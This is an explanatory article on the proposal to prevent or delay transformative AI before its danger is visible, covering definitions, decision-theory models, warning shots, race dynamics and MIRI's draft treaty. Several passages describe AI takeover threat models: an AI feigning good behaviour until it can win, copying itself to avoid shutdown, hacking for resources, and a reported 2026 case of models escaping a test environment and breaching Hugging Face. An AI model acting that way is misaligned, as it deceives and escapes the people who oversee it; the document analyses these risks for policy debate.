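# Preventing Transformative AI Before the Danger Is Visible: A Strategy Whose Success Is a Nonevent

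## What it means to prevent transformative AI in advance

Preventing transformative AI in advance is a proposed strategy in which governments would stop or delay the development of a technology that does not exist yet, before anyone can see the danger. Its supporters believe that a sufficiently powerful artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe from which humanity would never recover. If they are right and the strategy works, the catastrophe never happens, and the people who prevented it can point only to its absence. The idea grew out of research on human extinction, and much of its vocabulary comes from military thinking about when a state may strike first.

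### Transformative AI and superintelligence

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), an essay for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or bigger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves a lot to judgment, the essay added three more concrete descriptions and counted any AI that fits at least one: AI able to do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition; AI able to do, for about what it costs to employ people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages; and AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition itself. The definition depends on the AI's effect on the world, so an AI that lacks consciousness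 and many ordinary human abilities could still qualify.

Superintelligence is a narrower idea. It means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term. As Karnofsky pointed out, a superintelligence would very likely be transformative, but an AI that only sped up scientific research could be transformative without being a superintelligence.

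Katzke and Futerman (2024) observed in *The Manhattan Trap* that if AI spread through economies gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could probably keep up with the leader. Slow change also gives people time to notice and fix mistakes. The case for acting before any sign of danger is therefore strongest for superintelligence, which most of the proposals concern, even where the discussion around them uses the broader term "transformative AI".

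As of December 2026 neither exists. AI coding agents already play a crucial role in engineering new AI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026), and the total computing power that goes into the most advanced models doubles about every six months, according to figures in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026). Many of the largest AI organisations now treat human-level AI as a concrete target for the next decade, whereas ten years ago it was "far-fetched speculation", according to Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (2026).

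### The two feared outcomes

One fear is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or switch off an AI that acts against their interests. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gives an early and deliberately simple example, in which people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating machine, killing the person who asked. Nobody intends harm, but the AI has the wrong goal and enough power to pursue it.

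The other fear is that a rival gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else and keep doing so. Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The new AI would have to produce a sudden leap in military power, since a gradual gain would let competitors catch up or interfere. It would also have to break nuclear deterrence, because a state that can still credibly threaten nuclear retaliation has not lost. Whether AI could meet either condition is disputed. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could frustrate even a superintelligence's attempts to neutralise an enemy's nuclear forces, and others who think spies would soon erase any lead.

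People who worry about a rival gaining a decisive military lead often play down the risk of losing control of the AI, and vice versa, but the two worries share a premise. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to overpower a superpower's armed forces must also accept that losing control of it would threaten the state that built it. The speed of development that would make the military lead decisive would also leave the builders the least time to check that the system obeys them.

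### Preemptive and preventive action

Strategic studies distinguishes preemption from prevention by how near the danger is. *Striking First* (2006), a RAND study for the US Air Force by Karl Mueller and four colleagues, sets out the distinction. A state acts preemptively when it believes an enemy is about to attack and would rather strike first than second. The study's standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. A state acts preventively when the threat is further off and it would rather fight sooner than later, usually because it expects the balance of power to shift against it. Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility was preventive, as was the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. International law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence, but usually not a preventive one.

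Mueller and colleagues treat the two as ends of a continuum, and politicians have often blurred them. The 2002 US National Security Strategy used "preemption" for strikes against threats that were not yet imminent, and the loose usage has passed into writing about AI. Katzke and Futerman, for instance, describe a possible attack on American data centres and chip factories as preemptive because it would come before the superintelligence exists. In the stricter vocabulary that is exactly what makes it preventive. (Economists use "preemption" for something else again, deploying a technology first in order to beat a rival in a race.)

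By this test, nearly all proposals for stopping dangerous AI are preventive. A treaty against training systems that nobody has yet built is preventive, and so is a limit on the chips a country may buy. Switching off a particular AI after its operators catch it trying to escape their control would be preemptive. Most preventive measures for AI involve no attack, so the legal rules on force do not directly apply, but the military distinction still helps explain why these measures are hard to justify. A government facing an imminent attack can point to the enemy's preparations, while one acting preventively has to persuade others to accept burdens on the basis of a forecast.

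### Bostrom's "Existential Risks"

Much of the reasoning behind the strategy is already in Bostrom's 2002 paper. He sorted risks by how many people they affect and by whether those people could recover. The thinning of the ozone layer affected the whole world, but the world could endure it. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

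Humanity learned to manage epidemics, wars and industrial accidents by going through them many times. Bostrom argued that this approach of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it is "unworkable" for existential risks, because there is no second attempt. He called instead for foresight and a willingness to take decisive preventive action and bear its moral and economic costs. He added that respect for national sovereignty is no excuse for failing to act against a major existential risk.

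A later passage on preemptive action as a last resort shows how far he would go. His example is nanotechnology, not AI. He supposes that a laboratory has just built an assembler, a machine that can construct a wide range of objects to atomic precision. In his scenario, designs for self-replicating devices able to destroy the biosphere may already be on the internet, a defence against them is much harder to build, and other laboratories will soon have assemblers too. He hopes most countries would accept regulation and monitoring. The others should first face persuasion, then pressure, and force if everything else fails. The intervention should do no more than the aim requires, and it may be right to compensate the people of the country where it takes place. He thinks democracies should discuss all this early, because without public support they would struggle to act before a visible demonstration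 of the danger, and they cannot wait for one because "it might itself be the end".

Bostrom calls the strike "preemptive", although no one in his scenario is about to attack. He argues that merely going ahead with the technology, without adequate regulation, counts as an act of aggression, which lets him treat prevention as self-defence. A reader who rejects that argument has little reason to accept the strike. The scenario also assumes far more knowledge of the technology than anyone has of superintelligence, since the assembler already exists and the imbalance between attack and defence is predictable.

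In a 2002 paper, Bostrom considered superintelligence worth promoting rather than preventing. Its dangers, he wrote, are ones "we will have to face at some point no matter what", and getting it early would help with other risks. He doubted that any ban on a commercially valuable technology could be watertight, and preferred to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. He also counted a permanent halt to technological progress as an existential disaster in itself. Advocates of prevention can take their logic from this paper, but they need other grounds for applying it to AI.

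### The argument in four steps

The steps below are the reasoning behind the slogan that the only win is a nonevent, reconstructed from several writers. Someone can accept some steps without the rest.

1. The catastrophe cannot be undone. Afterwards nobody is in a position to repair the damage or try again.
2. It may come without usable warning: either no sign appears, or the signs come too late, or are too ambiguous, for people to act on.
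3. So effective action has to come before the danger is visible.
4. So success looks like nothing happening. Those who acted never see the catastrophe they averted.

Critics attack irreversibility less than any other step in the argument, partly because it is built into some definitions. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call harms "catastrophic" if they reach roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery, and "existential" if they do not allow recovery. They conclude that existential risks must be prevented because learning from failure is impossible "by definition". That is true, but it leaves open whether any real AI accident would be existential.

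The case for preventing transformative AI in advance needs premises beyond irreversibility. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, divided the best-known version of the case, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), into four claims: superintelligence is reachable with current techniques; systems that developers grow with these techniques will not have goals compatible with human survival; a superintelligence with incompatible goals would overpower human oversight; and the first lethal failure is final. Only the last claim is about irreversibility, so a sceptic can accept it fully and still reject the case because one of the other three seems improbable.

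The most direct support for the claim about warning is the strategic argument that an AI that understands its situation and wants something its makers would forbid has reason to behave well until it is confident of winning. Barrett and colleagues classify this as a simplification that is true enough to reason with, citing evidence that present AI systems have some awareness of their circumstances and a logical argument about what a clever adversary would do. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt, makes a milder claim. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* he compared AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. The driver knows that the edge is getting closer but not where it is, which is enough to justify braking without assuming that the danger is wholly invisible. If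 AI produced warning shots, meaning visible incidents short of catastrophe, the edge would be easier to locate.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from "it may come without warning" to "action must come first." It does not follow from the first two steps alone, because one also has to think that the danger is likely enough and that early action would be effective enough and not too burdensome. It also leaves open how early to act. Barrett and colleagues note that the case for an international ban needs two more claims, that a treaty is the best remedy and that it has to come now. They place superintelligence among systems with no predecessor and no mature theory, where experts can judge the quality of an argument but cannot check the argument or its conclusion against experience. Under that much uncertainty, they recommend building understanding through iterative development or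 gradual deployment. This is a careful form of the trial and error that Bostrom ruled out, and the disagreement is over whether a small trial can be relied on to stay small.

### Three meanings of "the only win is a nonevent"

The slogan may mean that a nonevent is necessary for success. If the catastrophe happens, prevention has failed, however many treaties governments signed or data centres they closed. This is nearly true by definition, provided that "nothing happens" refers only to the feared outcome. A world that prevents superintelligence might still see inspections, lawsuits, diplomatic crises and perhaps sabotage.

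If no catastrophe occurs, people who care only about survival have what they wanted, whatever the cause, but that is not enough for a government asking whether its policy was worth what it gave up. The catastrophe may never have been coming, something else may have stopped it, or it may only have been delayed. A ban that collapses after ten years, for example, could look successful until then. If the ban instead lasted forever, Bostrom's worry about permanent technological arrest would apply.

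The third possible claim, that a nonevent is evidence of success, is the one most likely to mislead. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some of the bomb's builders feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It did not, and physicists now know that it could not have, so no precaution prevented it. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time, because people have to act on their best current estimate, and he is right that a reasonable fear does not become foolish in hindsight. But the atmosphere's survival was not evidence that anyone had prevented a catastrophe. Nothing happens whether an action averted the catastrophe or there was never any danger, so a nonevent cannot by itself favour either explanation. Supporters of prevention need other evidence to show that it worked.

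### Who holds the view and who rejects it

MIRI (2026) advocates nearly the full strategy of preventing transformative AI in advance. It argues that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, and concludes that survival depends on delaying superintelligence for as long as necessary. Its researchers have drafted an international agreement to that end, but Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the political will for it does not yet exist.

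Campaigners have gathered a wider coalition around a more conditional demand. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the first signatories the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Some national security figures agree. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*,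 published by the London defence institute RUSI, a former British defence secretary argues for a ban and compares the danger to that of nuclear war. Others in the field prefer deterrence to prevention and would threaten to sabotage any bid for AI dominance.

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, takes a position between the camps. It thinks people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the group's proposal to delay the technology until 2040 so that the world is ready.

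Opponents reject different parts of the argument. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes that AI will improve itself explosively, and without that the danger would probably arrive more slowly and leave more time to react. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objects that a ban is not feasible. Its example, recounted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, is that Eddie Wu, head of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than 53 billion dollars of investment. An opinion piece in the magazine Mindplex, *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), calls the proposed ban futile and potentially dangerous. President Trump, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, argues for racing by saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Katzke and Futerman reply that the racers' own assumptions count against racing, because a superintelligence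 worth racing for would give rivals a reason to attack the project before it was finished.

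## When acting before the evidence is better than waiting

Someone can accept that an AI catastrophe would be permanent and might come without warning, and still prefer to wait, because early action would certainly require sacrifices and the danger may not exist. Engineers face a similar choice when deciding whether to reinforce a dam before anyone has found a crack in it. A small model from decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, helps show where the two sides disagree.

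### The decision rule

Suppose a government can act now or wait for evidence. Six quantities matter:

- p is the chance that the danger is real.
- L is the loss if the catastrophe happens.
- C is the cost of acting now, which the government pays whether or not the danger is real.
- e is the chance that early action prevents a real danger.
- w is the chance that a real danger gives a usable warning and late action then works.
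- K is the cost of late action.

If the government acts early, it pays C. The catastrophe still happens if the danger is real and the action fails, which has probability p(1 − e). The expected cost, meaning the average over all outcomes weighted by how likely they are, is therefore

C + p(1 − e)L

If the government waits, it pays nothing unless the danger is real. A real danger leaves it with a chance w of paying K and escaping, and a chance 1 − w of suffering L. The expected cost of waiting is

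p[wK + (1 − w)L]

Acting early is better when the cost of acting early is lower than the cost of waiting. Taking p(1 − e)L away from both sides leaves a simple rule, which is to act early when

p[wK + (e − w)L] > C

The left side is the expected saving from acting early. Acting early makes late action unnecessary, which saves wK, and changes the chance of escaping a real danger from w to e.

If p = 0.1 and e = 0.6, with L = 1000, C = 20 and K = 40 in any unit of value, acting early has an expected cost of 60. Whether that is better than waiting depends on w.

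| w | Expected saving from early action | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 31.2 | 71.2 | Act early |
| about 0.42 | 20 | 60 | Either |
| 0.5 | 12 | 52 | Wait |

Waiting saves money because the government pays for late action only if a warning comes. At w = 0.5, its expected spending on action is 2 if it waits, compared with a certain 20 if it acts early. Waiting also raises the expected loss from catastrophe from 40 to 50, but the 18 saved outweighs the 10 added, so waiting is better. At w = 0.3, the expected loss from catastrophe under waiting rises to 70, which exceeds the total of 60 for acting early, so acting early is better.

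The rule leaves out false warnings, which would make a government bear K when there was no danger, and late attempts that fail, which would make it bear both K and L. Both omissions make waiting look better than it is, though not by much in this example. If a harmless technology had a one in ten chance of setting off a false warning, and a real danger had a three in ten chance of provoking a late attempt that failed, the saving from early action at w = 0.5 would rise from 12 to 16.8, which is still less than 20.

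More importantly, the rule leaves out the possibility that a government that acts early could try again. If early action failed but left the chance of a later rescue unchanged, the condition for acting early would become pe[wK + (1 − w)L] > C, and the tipping point would move from about 0.42 to about 0.69. It is unclear whether a second try would be available. A failed treaty might leave behind inspectors and working relationships, or it might use up the trust that the next attempt needs, especially if people came to see the first alarm as false.

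Much of the dispute over preventing transformative AI comes from disagreement about w, the chance of a usable warning, though people usually argue about p, the chance of danger. Two people who both put p at 10% and agree on every cost can still reach opposite conclusions if one expects a usable warning and the other does not. The value of p also matters. With w at 0.3, someone who puts p below about 6% should wait.

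### Whether a warning would come, and whether it would help

A warning is usable only if it arrives while there is still time, people notice it and trace it to AI, they conclude that AI development needs restraint, and a workable way of restraining it is ready. If each of these four steps had an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, w would be about 0.41, just below the tipping point in the example.

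Yudkowsky and Soares think waiting for a warning would probably fail. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book, they argue that a superintelligence would give no warning, because an AI able to defeat humanity would not make mistakes that left people time to shut it down. Any disaster that served as a warning would have to come from a much weaker AI, and people could easily misread it. In their example, a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon, and AI companies might respond that the problem was AI in the wrong hands and that they must quickly build a better one to defend against pandemics.

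Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a large shock is enough to prompt action. Before COVID-19, biosecurity experts already worried about laboratory leaks and about gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more lethal or more infectious. Nobody could then rule out that a laboratory accident had started the pandemic, yet they wrote that such research was still largely unfettered around the world in August 2025. The example only partly supports them, because scientists never settled where the virus came from, so the harm was never tied to a cause. The same could easily happen with a pathogen designed with the help of AI, since the pathogen itself might not show that AI was used.

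Even people who interpret a warning correctly might not learn from it how to fix the problem. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to work out the probable causes, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when an AI system misbehaves, its developers cannot trace the fault this way, so they retrain the system until the behaviour becomes rare. On this view, a warning shot could justify stopping AI development but would do little to make continuing safe.

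An incident in July 2026 tested some of this. OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had escaped their closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate consequences were limited. Many people called the incident a warning shot, and OpenAI later used the phrase too.

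People drew different lessons from the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI said one of its models had caused. In KIRO 7's *AI models' breakout from human control brings a told-you-so moment*, Soares took it as "a warning shot to not make them smarter", while the computer scientist John Thickstun pointed out that the abilities that let models attack computer systems also help defend them, and that the story suited a company that needed to raise money. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Nvidia, the chipmaker, launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to share AI security tools, which Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* judged to be mostly a lobbying effort for open models. OpenAI tightened its controls.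 Less than two months after the disclosure, OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing their most advanced models to the public, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*.

People noticed the incident, traced it to AI and responded, mostly with better containment and more defensive AI. That is close to the misreading Yudkowsky and Soares predicted. A sceptic could fairly answer that containment was a proportionate response to a break-in that did limited damage, and that nobody knows how governments would respond to a worse one.

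The July incident did at least draw an official reaction. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), an essay written two weeks after the disclosure, reports that the leaders of a US House subcommittee called OpenAI in for a briefing and that 15 state attorneys general demanded that it preserve its data. Earlier incidents had drawn much less. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its AI to automate 80 to 90% of the work in several successful operations, and Congress responded with a single hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. The essay suggests that the July incident drew a stronger reaction partly because the AI companies themselves stressed its importance. If so, w depends to an uncomfortable degree on what the developers choose to publicise.

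### The checkpoints argument

Many sceptics expect w to be high because they think AI would have to pass several points where people could stop it before it became dangerous. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) collects versions of this view from books and the press and sets it out as a formal argument. On this view, before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, let it reach weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off. People could intervene at each step, so they can prevent the catastrophe by deciding well.

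The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote of an all-powerful doomsday computer, "The way to deal with this threat is straightforward: don't build one." Blake Richards and three colleagues argued that a superintelligence would have reason to preserve people until machines could run the economy alone, because it would need them to supply its energy and chips. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He has since said that AI poses an existential risk, though he was referring to malicious use.

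Swoboda and colleagues doubt every checkpoint that comes after superintelligence exists. A system that outperforms people at planning and persuasion could acquire money and computers without permission, get other resources by hacking, and copy itself in case people tried to shut it down. Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoint before superintelligence exists more promising, but it works only if people can tell they are about to build something dangerous and can then agree to stop. AI systems have shown abilities their developers did not foresee, and companies under competitive pressure have reason to play down the risk. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined it.

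Their criticism of the later checkpoints assumes a superintelligence that is already close to unbeatable, which is part of what the sceptics dispute. Their point about the earlier checkpoint does not depend on that assumption. It also shows that Pinker's advice does not really favour waiting, because deciding not to build the machine is early action. His remark therefore bears on e and does not change w.

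A better case for a high w rests on what would happen on the way to superintelligence. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) observes that the fictional takeover in Yudkowsky and Soares's book depends on a passive world, with no meaningful AI regulations and with intelligence agencies that blame an AI's cyberattacks on human hackers. Kraus thinks the real path could easily include job losses, autonomous weapons, scams and bioterrorism, which might alarm the public enough for governments to act. He also doubts that there is a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and the first one able to kill everyone. If capabilities grow without such a jump, each generation of AI gives some evidence about the next, and a cautious government could act on it in time.

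How fast AI improves therefore matters a great deal. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development, would leave less time to adapt, making preparation more urgent. It proposes measures including emergency plans for loss of control and ways to make institutions respond faster. Such preparation is a cheap form of early action that raises w, so it can make sense even for a government that has decided to wait.

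Both sides have reason to want such preparation. In 1988 a computer worm spread through the early internet, though its author had not meant it to do harm, and the US Department of Defense's research agency soon set up the first computer emergency response team. *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi*, from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, cites the worm to argue for investing in monitoring before AI has an incident like it. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point using the Iraq War. After the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because officials who already wanted to do so saw an opportunity. A minor AI disaster might lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way, but only if people in government had prepared beforehand.

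Some advocates think leaders could act without a disaster. *Warning shots a theory*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, compares AI with nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. According to the post, politicians who understood that an AI accident could kill them too would treat it like a possible war. A commenter replied that most people change their beliefs in response to something visceral and rarely in response to abstract predictions. The nuclear comparison has another weakness, since governments that understood the bomb in advance hurried to build it, and the talks on abolishing it began after Hiroshima and failed.

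### The doomed climber

Most safety work tries to stop AI systems from failing at all. In the philosophy paper *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue that this could make things worse. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not stop her from falling. It would be wrong to give it to her, because a fall from four feet breaks a few bones and a fall from higher up could kill her.

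The version for AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen. They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure, because they postpone the failure while AI keeps improving.
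4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a puzzle. They exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising the instruments does not make them more dangerous over time.

An optimist can deny the first premise and hope that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that each step towards near-perfect safety is harder than the last, while doing damage takes no precision. They add that even if AI's power to protect and its power to harm grew equally, chance would at some point put harm ahead, and the later this happened, the worse it would be. One can instead deny the second premise by hoping to limit the damage when safety fails, but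 they reply that repairing damage is harder than preventing it.

They are less persuasive about learning. They say that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb, so taking a longer view changes nothing. But a short fall saves the climber from a longer one only if she then stops climbing. If developers ignored a small disaster and carried on, the large one would still come, and allowing the small one would have achieved nothing. The argument therefore assumes that small failures work as warnings, which is the point in dispute. In a footnote, they admit they have no decisive answer to someone who hopes that one bad enough failure would end all climbing, though they call the hope naive.

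The argument does little to weaken the case for prevention. In a LessWrong comment on *AI Safety*, one reader objected that campaigners such as Yudkowsky mainly propose a halt. As long as a halt holds, it keeps AI from becoming more powerful, so the third premise does not apply. Cappelen and colleagues list a ban on some kinds of AI research among the policies their argument might support. The argument counts most heavily against a middle course, in which developers fix each visible fault and keep building stronger systems. Such repairs could lower w by removing small failures that might otherwise have alerted people to the danger.

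### What waiting is worth, and what rivals do to it

Economists who work on real options theory treat the ability to wait as valuable. A firm that can build a factory this year or next has something like a financial option, a right to invest later without an obligation to do so. By waiting, it may learn whether the market exists before it spends money it cannot get back, and this chance to learn is worth more when the market is more uncertain.

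The theory supports patience about regulation, but it also supports holding back development, because building a dangerous AI is an irreversible investment too. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the losses from delaying AI are finite and recoverable while the losses from ruin may be neither, and cites work by Martin Weitzman and other economists that supports strong precaution when the chance of catastrophe is deeply uncertain. This argument applies to a delay that people can end, but not to a permanent halt, which Bostrom counted as a disaster in itself.

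If caution is so valuable to the developers themselves, it is hard to see why they race. Tan's answer is a model of two rivals, such as the United States and China, deciding when to deploy an artificial general intelligence, or AGI, an AI that can do every cognitive task a person can. (Tan uses "preemption" in the economist's sense of getting in first.) In its simplest form the winner takes everything. Let V be the value of the AGI, I the cost of investing in it, D the cost of a global disaster to each player, and q the chance that the AGI turns out safe, which rises with the time spent on safety research. The player who deploys first, the leader, can expect

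qV − (1 − q)D − I

The other player, the follower, wins nothing but suffers the same disaster if the AGI goes wrong:

−(1 − q)D

Leading beats following when qV is greater than I. The size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision, because the disaster term is the same for both players and cancels out.

Suppose I = 10, D = 100 and q = 0.5. Leading is better than following once V exceeds 20, but the leader expects a net gain only once V exceeds 120. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". At V = 60, for example, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower 50, so each would rather deploy first. If D rises to 1000, the region extends from 20 to 1020, so a worse disaster widens the range in which players rush to deploy even though they expect to lose.

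A player that thinks it is more careful than its rival has a further reason to hurry. If it believes that its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.5 and its rival's with probability 0.3, leading gains it an extra 0.2 × 100 = 20 by lowering the chance of disaster. In the example, that would be enough to make it deploy even an AGI that was worth nothing.

Tan concludes that a warning shot alone will not stop the race. It would raise everyone's estimate of D, which cancels out, and it could even speed up players who trust themselves more than their rivals. It would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs. They could require a developer to deposit money that it forfeits if it deploys an uncertified system, although Tan concedes that no deposit could be large enough to match global ruin. Another option is to share the prize. In the example, promising the follower about 45% of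 the AGI's value would raise the racing threshold to the point where deployment benefits the two players combined.

The size of the disaster cancels out only when leading is compared with following. In a third outcome, nobody deploys and both players get nothing, which in the example is better than losing 30. A player who was confident that its rival would hold back should hold back too, and the size of the disaster then matters because it determines whether deploying alone is worthwhile. Tan discusses a 2025 RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the cost of misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that their players are deciding whether to start a race, while his are already in one and assume the rival will accelerate.

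The two results are therefore compatible, and they differ in whether each player trusts the other to wait. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could restore that trust while both rivals are far from the goal, but expects it to break down near the end, when a player who sees its rival about to succeed may deploy first in self-defence. He also leaves it to later research to value the option to wait, so the model can show that rivalry removes a reason for patience but not how much patience would otherwise be worth.

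Rivalry lowers w in the decision rule, because late action would have to restrain rivals when the prize was closest and they feared each other most. It also lowers e, since an early treaty needs the same countries to agree. The case for acting early therefore depends on agreement being easier while the prize is still distant.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

If L is large enough, the rule seems to justify almost anything. In the example with w = 0.3, early action is worthwhile only if the danger is at least about 6% likely. If the loss were a thousand times greater, perhaps because we counted all the future generations who would never live, a chance of one in 15,000 would be enough. With a still larger L, the rule would require a government to make huge sacrifices to prevent dangers that almost nobody believed in. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning Pascal's mugging, after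 a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades someone to hand over their wallet by promising an astronomically large reward.

The leading advocates of prevention can answer that their case does not rest on a tiny probability. Yudkowsky told a journalist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Kraus regards that figure as premature but adds that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high. Ordinary decisions partly support this view, since few people would board an aircraft with a 1% chance of crashing.

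That answer works only if the estimate deserves some trust. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. If that is right, nobody can say whether p is 50% or one in a million. Kraus responds that a lack of proof of danger is not proof of safety. But this response doesn't supply a number either, and anyone who multiplies an unknown probability by an immense loss can get whatever recommendation they already wanted.

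Either capping L or ignoring probabilities below some level stops the mugging, but both cutoffs are arbitrary. Ignoring small risks can also go wrong when there are many of them, because together they may be large.

The rule itself contains a better safeguard, because L favours early action only to the extent that early action is more likely to succeed than late action. If w were 0.65 and e only 0.6, a larger loss would strengthen the case for waiting. This safeguard works only if acting early rules out trying again later. If a government could do both, a large enough L would always favour trying early, and the mugging would return.

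Acting can also lead to enormous losses. If a ban carried even a small risk of permanent stagnation, or left people without a technology that might have prevented some other catastrophe, those losses would belong in C and could be of the same order as L. Enormous stakes can also tempt people to race. Cappelen and colleagues reject the view that a slim chance of an AI utopia is worth the risk of disaster, because great harm is much easier to bring about than a precisely aimed good. An argument from the size of the stakes alone can therefore support either a ban or a race, and choosing between them requires estimates of p, e and w.

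## The means of prevention and where each can fail

How likely early action is to work depends on its form. Advocates of prevention have proposed an international ban, control of the chips that AI needs, national laws, voluntary halts, attacks on projects that break the rules, and using one advanced AI to stop all the others. Several of these depend on each other. For example, the most detailed proposal for a ban relies on chip controls and national laws, and keeps attacks in reserve.

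### An international ban

That proposal is MIRI's draft agreement, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. A shorter version they presented at a 2026 conference has the same limits, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) is an informal digest of the same text.

The United States and China would run the agreement because most leading AI developers are in those countries. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that does the daily work. Other countries would have a reason to join because members would deny AI hardware to nonmembers.

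Under Article I of MIRI's agreement, members promise not to build superintelligence. Because nobody knows where the point of no return lies, they also promise not to permit work that brings superintelligence materially closer. This second promise makes the agreement stricter than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose nuclear-armed members promise only not to pass on weapons or help others get them. That treaty survived even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons, but MIRI's agreement would fail the first time anyone built a superintelligence.

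Article IV limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of a finished model above 10²³. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The ban would start slightly below the number of operations used to train the leading models of August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could exempt projects such as medical software and self-driving cars.

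Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. Once the technical body had prohibited a line of research, nobody could fund, teach or publish it. Scher and colleagues compare this to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it. American courts have never settled whether such secrecy is constitutional. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers and keep track of where they work. This looks manageable, since the top AI companies have perhaps 5,000 technical staff. But Scher and colleagues concede that a few people trying a different approach on ordinary computers might escape notice.

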